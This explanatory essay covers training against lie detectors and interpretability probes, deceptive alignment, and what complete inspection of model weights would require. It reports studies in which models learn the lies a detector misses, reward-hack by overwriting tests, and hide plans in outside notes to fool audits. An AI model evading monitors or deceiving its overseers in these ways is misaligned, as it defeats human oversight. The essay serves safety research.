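In reinforcement learning, a model writes responses, each response receives a reward, and training makes the well-rewarded ones more likely. Developers commonly add a KL penalty, a term that keeps the model's outputs close to those of a reference model, usually the same model before this stage of training. Training then tries to maximise

average reward − b × KL, where KL = average of ln(π(y)/π₀(y)).

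Here y is a response, π₀(y) and π(y) are its probabilities under the reference model and the new model, and b is the strength of the penalty. Both averages are over the new model's responses.

At the best possible set of probabilities, moving a little probability from one response to another can't help. Adding probability to response y changes the total at a rate of R(y) − b ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) − b, where R(y) is its reward, so this quantity must be the same for every response. Rearranging gives

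π(y) = π₀(y) × e^(R(y)/b) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Now suppose that the bad responses the inspection misses earn r more than all other responses. Then

odds of a missed bad response after training = odds before × e^(r/b).

For a difference of one unit of reward, the results are:

| Missed bad responses before training | Penalty b | Odds multiplied by | Missed bad responses after training |
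|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 | 22,026 | 69% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2 | 148 | 1.5% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 | 22,026 | 18% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.2 | 148 | 0.15% |

The rate of undetected misbehavior before training is the rate at which the model misbehaves multiplied by the share of cases the inspection misses. If a model misbehaves once in 1,000 responses and the detector catches 90% of cases, that rate is 1 in 10,000, and training raises it to 69%. With a detector that catches 99% of cases, the rate after training would be 18%. With the original detector and twice the penalty, it would be 1.5%.

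Completeness therefore helps surprisingly little. Missing a tenth as many cases offsets an increase of only 2.3 in r/b, because e^2.3 is about 10. A developer who improved the detector that much and then cut the penalty from 0.1 to about 0.08 would be back at 69%. But a strong penalty also limits changes that the developer wants. With b = 1, one extra unit of reward for a better kind of answer would multiply its odds by only 2.7.

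The calculation assumes that all other responses earn the same reward, that the inspection misses the same responses every time, that the reference model stays fixed, and that training reaches the best possible probabilities. The last assumption is the least realistic. Training can only reinforce responses that the model produces, so a real run may stop well short of the probabilities the formula gives. If rates stayed at their starting values, 150,000 responses would include about 15 examples of a behaviour with a rate of 1 in 10,000, and probably none of a behaviour with a rate of 1 in a million.

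### Training with a lie detector

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) measured what happens in practice. They considered a company whose cheap human raters prefer a convincing lie to the truth and whose expensive raters recognise lies. It can't afford to have the expensive raters check every response, so it uses a lie detector to choose which ones they see.

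The researchers built a dataset of about 65,000 examples, each with background information, a question, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one example, an entertainment app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened recently. The truthful answer describes the incident, and the deceptive one denies that anything happened. The researchers counted an answer as deceptive only if it contradicted the background information, which avoids most of the difficulty of defining deception.

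The detector was a probe on the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, trained on 5% of the examples. Simulated raters then compared the answers in the remaining examples, using these rewards:

| Response | Reward |
|---|---|
| Lie that the detector misses | 2 |
| Truthful answer | 1 |
| Lie that the detector catches | −1 |

The raters' chance of preferring an answer was proportional to e raised to its reward, so they chose a missed lie over the truth about 73% of the time. The researchers used these choices to train the model in two ways. In on-policy training, the model writes its own answers, and a reward model trained to imitate the raters scores them. In off-policy training, the model learns directly from the existing pairs of answers.

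With on-policy training, more than 85% of the trained model's answers were deceptive when the detector's true positive rate fell below about 75%. That share was 8% when the rate was 95%. Off-policy training was much less sensitive to the detector's true positive rate, and kept deception under 25% at realistic rates. Cundy and Gleave suggest this is because a model learning from fixed pairs has little opportunity to discover which of its own lies would go undetected.

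With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, on-policy training with a KL penalty below 0.05 produced around 90% undetected lies, but stronger penalties reduced deception towards zero. The penalty made much less difference with a detector that caught about 90%.

These results fall between two simple predictions. Suppose first that the model can't tell which lies the detector will miss. If the detector catches a share t of them, the average reward for lying is

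−1 × t + 2 × (1 − t) = 2 − 3t.

This exceeds the reward of 1 for telling the truth only if t is below one third, so even a poor detector would be enough to give honesty the higher reward. The other prediction is that the model learns to exploit the missed lies fully. If the reference model lied in 1% of its answers and the detector missed 5% of those lies, missed lies would start at 1 in 2,000 answers. With b = 0.1, the default in the experiment, they would end at about 92%, compared with the 8% that the researchers observed. The comparison is loose because the reward model had its own scale, but the gap is large.

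One likely reason for the gap is that the reward model had few missed lies to learn from when the detector was good. Cundy and Gleave also tried training a reward model directly on the rewards, which generally led to more deception at the same true positive rate. With a detector that caught 88% of lies, this reward model recognised about 35% of the missed lies as missed, and roughly a quarter of the final answers were deceptive. With a detector that caught 70%, it recognised about 55%, and deception reached about 90%. They doubt that the reward model's accuracy fully explains the increase. But if honesty depends partly on a reward model failing to learn what its raters prefer, a better reward model could lead to more deception.

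It also matters whether an inspection's misses are random or consistent. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained a small model on programming problems where it could cheat by overwriting the tests. They compared real monitors with artificial ones, made by flipping some correct verdicts at random. Artificial monitors that were right 70% or 90% of the time suppressed cheating at least as well as real monitors of equal or higher accuracy. Random errors leave no pattern for training to exploit, whereas a probe that reads only one layer has the same gaps every time.

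Cundy and Gleave also built a detector from 1,598 sparse autoencoder features whose labels mentioned lying or something similar. It scored an AUROC of 0.903, compared with 0.993 for the probe on the raw activations. The labelled features evidently lacked some of the information about deception that the activations contained.

### Larger models and unfamiliar data

Larger models could make this method work better, because their internal representations may be easier for a detector to read, or worse, because their reward models may be better at learning which lies the raters like. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) repeated the on-policy experiment with Llama models of 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. They adjusted the penalty during training so that every model ended up about equally far from its reference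 model, at a KL divergence of about 0.15.

With a 99% detector, undetected deception fell from 34% of responses in the smallest model to 14% in the largest. When the detector was weak, larger reward models were better at preferring the lies it missed, but larger reference models lied less to begin with, which made up for this. The trend was also clear with an 80% detector but less reliable below that, and the researchers ran few experiments on the largest model.

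The trend is encouraging, but 14% is still high for a detector that initially caught 99% of lies. Part of the difference arises because the researchers counted undetected lies with a stricter threshold, which flags fewer responses. Even so, few of the trained model's responses were lies that the detector caught, so it missed most of the remaining lies. The detector's true positive rate before training is therefore a poor guide to how well it catches the lies that remain afterward.

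The method also depended heavily on the detector's training data. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared detectors trained on the same dataset as the model with detectors trained on other examples of lying. They set every detector to catch 90% of lies. The table gives the share of honest responses that each wrongly flagged.

| Detector's training data | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Same dataset | 0.3% | 1.9% |
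| MASK, the honesty test with role-played scenarios | 3.7% | 43% to 67% |
| Simple true and false statements | 14% | Not reported |

In another test, the researchers trained the detector on answers written by other models and applied it to the model's own answers. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the detector flagged more than half of the truthful answers at high true positive rates, so it would save experts little time.

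A developer can therefore often reach a high true positive rate by lowering the threshold, but on unfamiliar data this may produce too many false alarms to be practical. It is also hard to know where to set the threshold. The researchers could set each detector to catch 90% of lies because they had labels for the new data, which a developer worried about an unfamiliar kind of deception would not have.

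All of these experiments used lies that anyone could identify by reading the background information. They show how training responds to an incomplete detector, but if a model concealed its own aims, raters and researchers would have much less to check its statements against.

### Rewarding a model for correcting itself

Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, has used probes as a training reward for a different purpose, to reduce hallucinations (false factual claims). Its paper *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, February 2026) reported 58% fewer hallucinations from Google's Gemma 3 12B.

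Their system works in four steps:

1. One probe finds the parts of an answer that make factual claims.
2. Another estimates whether each claim is false.
3. When a claim looks false, the model decides whether to keep it, retract it or correct it, and writes a suitable passage.
4. Two further probes score retractions and corrections, and training rewards the model for high scores.

The researchers trained the probes on judgments by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could search the web. The trained probes cost about a ninetieth as much per correction as using Gemini each time.

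The 58% reduction is for the trained model with the probes still running alongside it. Only 10 percentage points came from the model making fewer false claims by itself. The other 48 points came from inserting corrections into the answer as the model wrote it. Of these, 35 came from the model being less likely to build on earlier mistakes, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. At each flagged claim, the system also generated 32 possible responses and used the probes to choose among them. According to Goodfire's overview of the work, *Features as Rewards*, the original model achieved a reduction of about 31% without any training when it used the same probes and inserted its corrections.

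The researchers took several precautions:

- The reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processed the trained model's text. Changes in the trained model's own activations therefore couldn't raise the score unless they changed the text.
- The reward also depended on the original model's judgment of whether the text was readable and on topic.
- The probes were simple, which limited the number of odd patterns they could learn to reward.
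- The probes that detected false claims played no direct part in the reward.

The reward probes chose good corrections about as well from the trained model's activations as from the original model's, although the researchers checked this on only one training run. The trained model also made about as many factual claims per answer (63.4, compared with 63.6 before training), so it hadn't reduced its errors just by saying less. This is some evidence that the probes were robust to training in Hubinger's sense, at least under this amount of training pressure.

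The formula suggests why this may have been an easier case than the lie detector. Cundy and Gleave's raters gave a missed lie one unit more reward than the truth, so some deception always scored highest. Goodfire's model could get a high score by honestly retracting a claim, so a bad correction that fooled the probe would have scored little higher. If the advantage r is only 0.1 and b is 0.1, the odds of a missed bad response rise by a factor of 2.7, compared with 22,026 when r is 1. Before training on an incomplete inspection, a developer should therefore check whether an honest response can score nearly as high as a successful deception.

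Goodfire has a commercial interest in these results, and the evaluation was not fully independent. Gemini graded the final answers with much the same prompts and tools that had produced the probes' training labels, so any errors it repeated could have made the improvement look larger, although the researchers also audited the results by hand. Goodfire says using a frozen copy lets it scale up training without the model learning to evade its monitors. Prasad and colleagues are more cautious, and accept that further optimisation could plausibly change the result. The system was also far from complete, since the detection probes caught only 56% of the trained model's hallucinations when it inserted its corrections.

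### The dispute over a ban

Some AI safety writers call training on interpretability tools "the most forbidden technique". The objection is that optimisation pressure on an interpretability technique eventually degrades it. In *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* (6 February 2026), Benson wrote that Goodfire's plans seemed to involve this kind of training and asked whether the company was managing the risks properly.

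"Eventually" needs qualifying, because with a fixed reference model and a fixed penalty, the optimal probabilities stay the same however long training continues. At b = 0.2, missed bad responses that start at 1 in 10,000 approach 1.5%. But if developers run a second round with the newly trained model as the reference, the odds are multiplied by 148 again, and the figure reaches 69%. Two rounds at b = 0.2 have the same effect as one at b = 0.1. The objection is therefore much stronger against a company that keeps training successive models on the same probe than against a single restrained run. It is also stronger when the penalty is weak, and Cundy and Gleave note that developers of reasoning models use ever lower values of b.

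Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind argues in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* that people should study the technique before deciding what it is good for. He says he doesn't know whether training against one probe would also damage quite different tools, such as activation oracles, or whether a developer who trained against a frozen probe could then train a new one that works on the finished model. He hopes interpretability will become reliable enough to be an important part of auditing models, but warns against assuming it will.

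A ban would also have drawbacks. Developers have to train models to be honest, and any measure of honesty they use can miss things. Cundy and Gleave's cheap raters preferred convincing lies, so training without the detector would have rewarded deception even more. Forbidding training on a signal from the model's internals makes sense only if the alternatives are better or the signal is more valuable for another purpose.

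One comment on Nanda's essay says that critics object to Goodfire mainly because of its supposed plan to charge frontier AI companies for help using model internals in training. The commenter wants interpretability tools to remain the held-out test set for alignment. A test set is data that developers keep out of training so that they can check whether a model has really learned its task. Someone who replied doubted that this was Goodfire's plan and thought it would be a bad one.

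This criticism and Nanda's argument are largely compatible. Research on a small model doesn't stop the tools from being used to test a frontier model, and it could show which tools still work after a model is trained against them. A company that trained its most capable model against every interpretability tool it had would lose its best independent check on that model. Other defenders of the technique also attach conditions, as in the essay *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*.

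### Keeping some measures out of training

The test-set argument does not require a ban on all such training, because developers could train on some measures and reserve others for checking the result. For example, a developer might train on a probe at one layer and reserve probes that read other layers and were trained on different examples. Cundy and Gleave recommend a detector that catches more than 90% of lies, a strong penalty and off-policy training, with additional held-out monitoring to check the result.

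Even a weak held-out detector can reveal that a training run has failed. Suppose the share of responses that are bad but missed by the inspection rises from 1 in 10,000 to 69% during training. A random sample of 1,000 responses would have had about a 90% chance of containing none of them before training, but would contain about 690 afterwards. A held-out detector that caught only 30% of these would flag about 200, far more than a 1% false positive rate could explain.

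Checking the model with a held-out detector works only if that detector doesn't share the first one's blind spots. Wong and colleagues tested this by training a model against one language-model judge and then giving its responses to three other judges not used in training. The first judge's accuracy fell by 43%, and the others' fell by 34%, 33% and 30%, so most of the drop carried over. These estimates are uncertain because they come from only three training runs, and stronger judges or different prompts might have done better. Still, a company that validated its model with another judge of this kind would have been much too confident.

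Different kinds of measure may share fewer weaknesses, but developers would need to test this. They could train a small model against one measure, as Wong and colleagues did, and see which of the others stop working. Probes, activation oracles and behavioural tests would be worth including, because Nanda's question about damage to other tools remains open.

A held-out measure also becomes less reliable if developers keep changing the training until it no longer flags a problem, because they are then selecting models that pass it. They can slow this down by using the measure rarely and keeping another for the final decision.

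Behaviour that only rare prompts trigger is harder to check for. The 69% figure applies only if bad responses can appear in answer to any prompt. If a model deceives people on only one prompt in a million, a random sample of 1,000 responses would almost certainly contain no deception, however common training had made it on those rare prompts.

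## What comprehensive interpretability would require and guarantee

Comprehensive interpretability would let an inspector rule out a behaviour, even one that almost no prompt triggers, by showing that nothing in the weights can produce it. Nobody has achieved this for a language model of any size, but the attempts so far make it fairly clear what it would take.

### Five requirements

The requirements below can serve as a checklist for any method said to cover a whole model. The first four come mainly from Wentworth and the last from Hubinger.

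| Requirement | Question to ask of a proposal | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Divide the whole model into parts | Do the parts add up to the model, with nothing left over? | Sparse autoencoders leave an error that contains information the model uses |
| Rule out interactions outside the known channels | Could parts affect each other by a route the account omits? | Backup heads in GPT-2 small supply the name when the usual heads are gone |
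| Connect internal structures to things in the world | What shows that a structure stands for what its label says? | A probe for lies picks up an instruction to lie |
| Define the dangerous property | Would two inspectors agree on whether a mechanism counts? | The model that described some loan applicants harshly may or may not have planned it |
| Keep the result valid under training | Are the answers still right after developers train on them? | Models trained against a lie detector learn the lies it misses |

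A method that doesn't meet one of these requirements can still find a lot, but it can't support a claim that something is absent from the entire model. The fifth requirement applies only if developers use the results to change the model.

### Boundaries inside the network

Wentworth would start by looking for natural boundaries. He wants to find chunks of the network that interact with the rest only through a limited channel, much as the modules of a computer program exchange data through a fixed interface, and to rule out every other interaction. Statisticians call such a boundary a Markov blanket. Once you know the values in the channel, the rest of the network tells you nothing more about the chunk:

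P(chunk | channel, rest of network) = P(chunk | channel)

Boundaries like this would greatly shrink the search. GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads form about 2 × 10⁴³ possible sets. If the heads fell into 12 groups of 12, with a known channel between each group and the others, an inspector could check the 4,096 possible sets inside each group, then treat each group as one unit and check the 4,096 combinations of groups. That would take about 53,000 checks. The real heads don't separate this cleanly, because they all read from and write to the same residual stream.

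The boundary also has to hold on every input. The equation can hold for ordinary text but fail on an unusual prompt that activates a connection which normally carries nothing. Even a tiny leak across the boundary could matter, because a single bit is enough to signal whether someone is testing the model.

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) found about 331 million direct connections to rule out, even in a model with one layer and 2.9 million weights. They multiplied out the model's matrices to get the connections among its input tokens, positions, transcoder features and output tokens. Some of these connections are by-products of fitting many features into few dimensions. For example, the strongest direct connection from the token "IN" to an output token favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text.

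The researchers then estimated how much each connection affects the model's predictions. Removing the least influential 70% raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. The remaining 15% is still about 50 million connections, 17 times the number of weights in the model. The researchers suspect that a better choice of units would make the connections much sparser.

An inspector can't ignore the connections the researchers removed. They measured influence on training text, so a connection that matters only after a very unusual prompt would look as inert as the one from "IN" to "utions".

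Wentworth's next step is to connect the structures inside the boundaries to things that people recognise in the world. An inspector might find a chunk that compares two numbers and picks the option with the higher one. The arithmetic would be the same whether the chunk was choosing the more convenient flight or the more believable lie, so the inspector has to know what the numbers stand for. Wentworth expects this to require progress on the general problem of matching the concepts inside a learned system with human ones.

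Wentworth also considers looking only for the components of agency, such as goals, world models and search, without working out what everything else represents. This would require mathematical definitions that capture every potentially dangerous form of goal-seeking. He is somewhat sceptical that this approach would work for aligning AI.

### Ruling out something that deception needs

Hubinger suggests a different way to narrow the search in *A transparency and interpretability tech tree*. In what he calls precursor checking, developers look for something that deception requires and that is easier to check than deception itself. His example is planning far ahead. A model that cares only about the immediate future has no obvious reason to behave well now so that it can pursue other aims after training. The argument has two premises:

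- Every deceptively aligned model plans far ahead.
- No part of this model plans far ahead.

If both are true, the model is not deceptively aligned. The second premise is still a claim that something is absent, so verifying it requires a comprehensive inspection. But developers could enforce it from the start of training, before there is a deceptive model that could evade the check.

The argument fails if a model can deceive without the precursor. Hubinger acknowledges that a model with a short planning horizon might cooperate with future versions of itself, so that together they act like one model with a long horizon. He also points out that a deceptive model could store a commitment in a retrieval database, an outside collection of text it can search. The database could also hold a long-term plan, so the model would only have to work out the next step each time.

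Another candidate for the precursor is a model's representation of the fact that training selects it for some objective, which deceptive alignment also requires. The problem is that any model trained on text about AI could represent this fact. Hubinger doubts that developers could keep even the existence of interpretability tools out of a large language model's training data.

A precursor check can also mislead if harmless models often have the precursor. Suppose 100 of 1,000 models are deceptively aligned, and 20 of those 100 don't plan far ahead. Developers run a perfect check for long-range planning and discard every model that plans far ahead.

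| Harmless models that plan far ahead | Models that pass | Deceptive share of those that pass |
|---|---|---|
| None | 920 | 2.2% |
| Half | 470 | 4.3% |
| 90% | 110 | 18% |

In the last row, a model that passes is more likely to be deceptive than one picked at random before the check. Planning ahead helps with many tasks, so capable models may well be closer to the last row than the first.

Hubinger would train the precursor away instead of discarding the models that have it. If this made the other 80 deceptive models harmless, only 2% of the 1,000 would still be deceptive. But the developers would lose whatever long-range planning was useful for, and the training would favour any form of deception that works without such planning.

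### Decomposing the weights

One research programme tries to split all of a model's weights into simple parts that add up to the original. It is motivated partly by the fact that replacement networks, such as transcoders, can reproduce a model's outputs without following the same steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this on a toy model whose real circuit is known. The replacement can turn a chain of several steps into a sum of single-step shortcuts that match the model's behaviour. An inspector looking for planning could therefore miss the relevant steps.

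Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, proposed the first version of the method. They treated all the weights, θ, as one long list of numbers and wrote it as a sum of components of the same length:

θ = P₁ + P₂ + P₃ + …

Each component should be simple, and the model should need only a few of them for any one input. For each input, the method estimated which components mattered most, added up only those, and trained them so that the sum reproduced the model's original output. But each component took up as much memory as the whole model, so the method was impractical for large models. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) instead uses much smaller parts and tests them by weakening random combinations of them.

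In April 2026, a team led by researchers at Goodfire reported applying a third version to a complete language model. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, proceed as follows:

1. They write each weight matrix as a sum of parts plus a remainder, W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ. Each part reads one direction, v, and writes another, u. If v is (1, −1) and u is (0, 2), the input (3, 1) gives a reading of 3 − 1 = 2, and the part adds 2 × (0, 2) = (0, 4) to the output. The input (2, 2) gives a reading of 0, so the part adds nothing.
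2. A second network estimates how much each part matters at each token, from 0 (removable) to 1 (necessary).
3. They weaken or remove the parts that seem not to matter. Some combinations are random, and a search picks others to do as much damage as possible.
4. They adjust the parts and the second network to keep the damaged model's output close to the original.
5. Penalties discourage the method from marking many parts as necessary, from using the same part too often, and from leaving much in the remainder.

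The deliberately damaging combinations in step 3 are the main innovation. Suppose one part adds 5 to a score and another subtracts 5. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so a test that removed every supposedly unnecessary part at once could miss that they matter. Removing either one alone shifts the score by 5, so the new method counts both as necessary.

The new test also excludes a decomposition that would otherwise score perfectly but explain nothing. For every training text, someone could invent a part that reproduces the model's output on that text and count everything else as unnecessary. The result would be a giant lookup table, which fails the new test because adding the other parts back in various combinations would disrupt the output. When a decomposition passes, the parts needed for one text, combined with those needed for another, should still work for both. Bushnaq and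 colleagues hope to build up from such local explanations to an account of the whole model.

The researchers' model has four layers and 67 million weights. That count includes the tables that convert tokens to activations and back, which they did not decompose. The method found about 10,000 active parts in the other matrices, and the model used an average of 205 of them per token. Many of the parts respond to a recognisable kind of text. When the researchers removed two parts involved in closing angle brackets, the model's probability for ">" in one example fell from 55% to 5%.

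Decomposing a model doesn't make it any less capable, but the parts don't fully reproduce it. The table shows how much of the original pretraining compute it would take to train a model to the same loss as the one rebuilt from the parts.

| Weights used | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All the parts, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
| Random weakening of parts that seem not to matter | 2.84 | 27% |
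| Only parts with an estimated importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only parts with an estimated importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The last two rows matter most to an inspector because they show how much performance remains when an explanation lists only the parts that seem necessary. Those parts predict text about as well as the original model did when its training was roughly a tenth complete. OpenAI's autoencoder for GPT-4 also recovered about 10%, but it replaced only one layer. The comparison is still little evidence of how the method would work on a frontier model, because GPT-4 is vastly larger than the model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed.

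The test with damaging combinations was also only partly successful. After 20 steps of searching for a bad combination, the KL divergence between the damaged and original models' predictions was 0.83 (0 would mean identical predictions). After 320 steps, it was 40.2. So removing some sets of supposedly unnecessary parts changes the output drastically. This doesn't prove that those parts contain a hidden mechanism, because nobody removes parts of a model when using it. Bushnaq and colleagues also argue that requiring complete robustness would be too strict, since a thorough enough search can exploit random noise in parts that play almost no role. But they don't know how much robustness is enough, so we can't yet safely assume that parts labeled unnecessary do nothing.

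Even a perfect list of parts would leave the computation partly unexplained. The researchers drew graphs of how strongly parts influence one another, but no one can calculate the model's answer from such a graph because it doesn't show how the parts combine at the non-linear steps. The researchers also traced only two behaviours in detail, by hand, and found that the full graph for closing brackets was far more complicated than the 14-part summary.

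### Training with mostly zero weights

Another programme trains models to be simpler. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, published by OpenAI researchers in November 2025, describes language models in which nearly all the weights are zero. After each training step, the researchers kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They kept fewer weights as training went on, until only about one in 1,000 was left in the sparsest models. At that level, a neuron that could have had 2,000 inputs would have about two.

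A zero weight helps support absence claims because it rules out a direct connection on every possible input, including untested ones. Leo Gao, the first author, argues in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* that zero weights are a very straightforward way to be sure that interactions are sparse and that there are no interference weights like the one from "IN" to "utions". Two parts can still affect each other indirectly, but an inspector has far fewer routes to check.

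The researchers tested the models on 20 simple Python programming tasks. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that performed well when every other part of the model was fixed at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall loss. The circuit that closes quoted text has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects quotation marks, another records whether they are single or double, and an attention head copies that record to where the closing mark belongs.

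Understanding a circuit also let the researchers predict a mistake. The model tracks how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over the text so far. A long list should therefore dilute this average and make the model close one bracket when it needs two. Tests confirmed this, and long lists caused the same mistake in ordinary models of similar ability. The successful prediction is good evidence that the explanation describes a real mechanism, because it went beyond the examples the researchers had used to find that mechanism.

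The explanations still cover individual tasks, not the whole model. The main components of the quotation circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and only 9 of them belong to the circuit. Six channels in the bracket circuit have 283 such connections. An inspector claiming that something is absent from the model would also have to account for the connections outside the circuits.

The sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power for training and use as ordinary models of similar ability, and the researchers don't expect them ever to match frontier models. At a given size, setting more weights to zero makes a model less capable. Making the model larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improves both capability and interpretability, but the researchers had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Barez and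 colleagues still describe this as a challenge in 2026. Hubinger allows developers to use models designed for inspection as long as the models remain competitive, and a model that needs a thousand times as much computing power clearly fails that condition.

Larger sparse models have so far been less sparse or more specialised. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) uses models with about 416 million weights, trained only to predict steps in computer-checked proofs.

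At the sparsest setting in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, 90% of the weights are zero and roughly 42 million remain nonzero.

The researchers also linked a sparse model to an ordinary one by training "bridges" that translate activations between the two at every layer. They then changed the sparse model's record of the quotation mark from double to single. When they translated this change to the ordinary model, it became much more likely to close the text with a single mark. The result is preliminary, but it suggests that developers could save compute by training a sparse model to imitate a frontier model only on a narrow range of text that matters for safety, such as text involving deception. An absence claim based on that sparse model would cover only that range.

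Small circuits can also be wrong. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the work with two-layer models trained on simple stories and mostly confirmed that sparse models have smaller circuits. It then ran the circuit search on a nonsense task, in which the text after a male name should continue with "is" and the text after a female name with "when". The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was more than 95% accurate, although the model had no reason to have learned this task. The sensible version, choosing "he" or "she", took about 10 nodes.

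In another test, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names. Drori searched for circuits using only prompts in which the names had opposite genders. Many of the circuits just output the pronoun that didn't match the second name, so they failed almost every time when both names had the same gender. The full model was right on 81% of those prompts, so it must have been doing something else.

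Drori blames the search method, not sparse training itself. He also replaced the discarded parts with zeros, whereas OpenAI used averages, and he thinks averages might have given more faithful but much larger circuits. A commenter who works on weight decomposition had seen similar problems and proposed the remedy used in that programme, which is to let an adversary choose which discarded parts to restore.

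In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) removed one weight at a time and recorded where in a large body of text the model's predictions changed, so they didn't have to choose tasks. A language model then wrote a short rule describing those places, such as "after a verb of speaking". To test the rule on new text, the researchers restored the weight only where the rule applied. The rule passed if this recovered at least 75% of the weight's effect and restoring the weight everywhere else recovered at most 25%. The table gives the share of nonzero weights whose rules passed reliably.

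| Model | Weights set to zero | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | About 99% | 15% |
| Drori's sparse model | About 98% | 9.6% |
| Drori's ordinary model | None | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, another ordinary model | None | 0.4% |

Sparse training clearly helps, but most of the remaining nonzero weights have no reliable rule. Counting every zero as explained would give OpenAI's model a score of about 99.15%, even though 85% of its nonzero weights are unexplained. Many of those have almost no effect on ordinary text, but only about a quarter of the weights with the largest effects have a reliable rule. A rule also describes only when a weight matters, not what it contributes.

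Limiting activations instead of weights may require fewer resources. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories and allowed only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer to be active at a time. The model needed eight times as many neurons as an ordinary model with the same loss, but its neurons were much easier to describe. In one example, 11 neurons were enough to reproduce 95% of the model's probability for the word "eat". When the researchers removed those 11, the model still gave the word a fifth of its original probability, so other neurons must also contribute.

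In a comment on the announcement of *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method would scale to a model's high-level goals and principles, which presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels. OpenAI's researchers accept that complex behaviour in capable models might have no simple description. Neither programme has defined a dangerous property or tested whether its results still hold when a model is trained against them.

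### What a complete inspection would establish

If a method did meet all five requirements, an inspector could make a statement of this form:

With these weights, and for every input up to a stated length, no set of parts implements mechanism M.

Comprehensive interpretability would cover prompts that nobody has thought of, and it would leave no unexamined place where M could be missed. It would describe how a model produces its answers, whereas the compact proofs bound how often those answers are right. Because it would miss no bad responses, it would also remove the main danger of training on an inspection, which is that training makes the missed ones more common.

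A completeness guarantee applies only to the weights that the inspector examined. Bushnaq and colleagues edited one of their model's roughly 10,000 parts, and the model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces. They picked an easy case and the edit had some side effects, but it shows that a small change can alter behaviour, so developers would have to inspect a model again after any further training. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest, but have not yet tried, describing each training step by the parts it strengthens, weakens or creates, which might reduce the work of repeat inspections.

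Inspecting the weights can also miss a plan if the model has outside memory or tools, because a model that can follow written instructions doesn't need to store every plan in its weights. It might save a note with an instruction to report good results until an audit is over, then read and follow it the next day. An inspector could correctly certify that the weights contain no such plan, but to rule out the behaviour, they would also have to consider what the notes could contain and what the model would do with them.

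Models can likewise do things together that none of them does alone. In the loan example, the harsh wording of one copy's summaries caused harm only because a second copy responded to it. A certificate for each model would not cover that signal unless the inspector also treated the messages between them as a channel and examined the whole system.

Finally, someone has to choose M. A certificate that the loan model contains no strategic deception could be accurate even if the model still discriminated in ways that involved no strategy. Hubinger makes a similar point about the highest of his eight levels, where developers could reliably train any property they wanted into a model but would still have to decide what sort of model to train. He expects this decision to be easier than the interpretability itself, and mentions some candidates that seem quite safe to him, including a model that directly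 translates what it knows into answers and one that simulates alignment research. Both descriptions would have to be much more exact before an inspector could check a set of weights against them.

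## Deciding how far to rely on an incomplete inspection

Developers have to decide whether to release a frontier model without a completeness guarantee, and outside reviewers have to decide whether to trust their judgement. How much an incomplete inspection should count depends on what other checks there are and whether they would fail at the same time.

### Nanda's case for several imperfect defences

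Neel Nanda, who runs Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, used to think studying a model's internals was the only realistic route to highly reliable safeguards. In May 2025 he argued that no current approach, including interpretability, is likely to provide such safeguards for superintelligent systems. He suggested that "highly reliable" might mean a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe.

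Part of Nanda's argument is that proving a negative is very hard. Models seem to contain some clean structure and a long tail of messy special cases. He guesses that deception would be in the clean part, but he can't be sure, and he doesn't know whether understanding 99% of a model would be enough to rule it out. Behavioural tests have a different weakness, which is that a model may behave well because it recognises the test. He therefore wants developers to combine imperfect defences, including interpretability. He told the podcast host Robert Wiblin in July 2025 that finding deceptive AI even "mediumly reliably" would be incredibly helpful.

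One of his examples in that interview shows how a claim of absence can go wrong. Researchers edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and it then gave directions to Rome when asked how to get to the tower. The edit seemed to have replaced the old fact, but it may only have drowned it out. If someone mentions the Eiffel Tower and then asks where Barack Obama was born, such a model may answer "Rome". A developer who wants to show that a model no longer knows how to make a biological weapon has the same problem, because suppressed knowledge looks like missing knowledge but is much easier to bring back.

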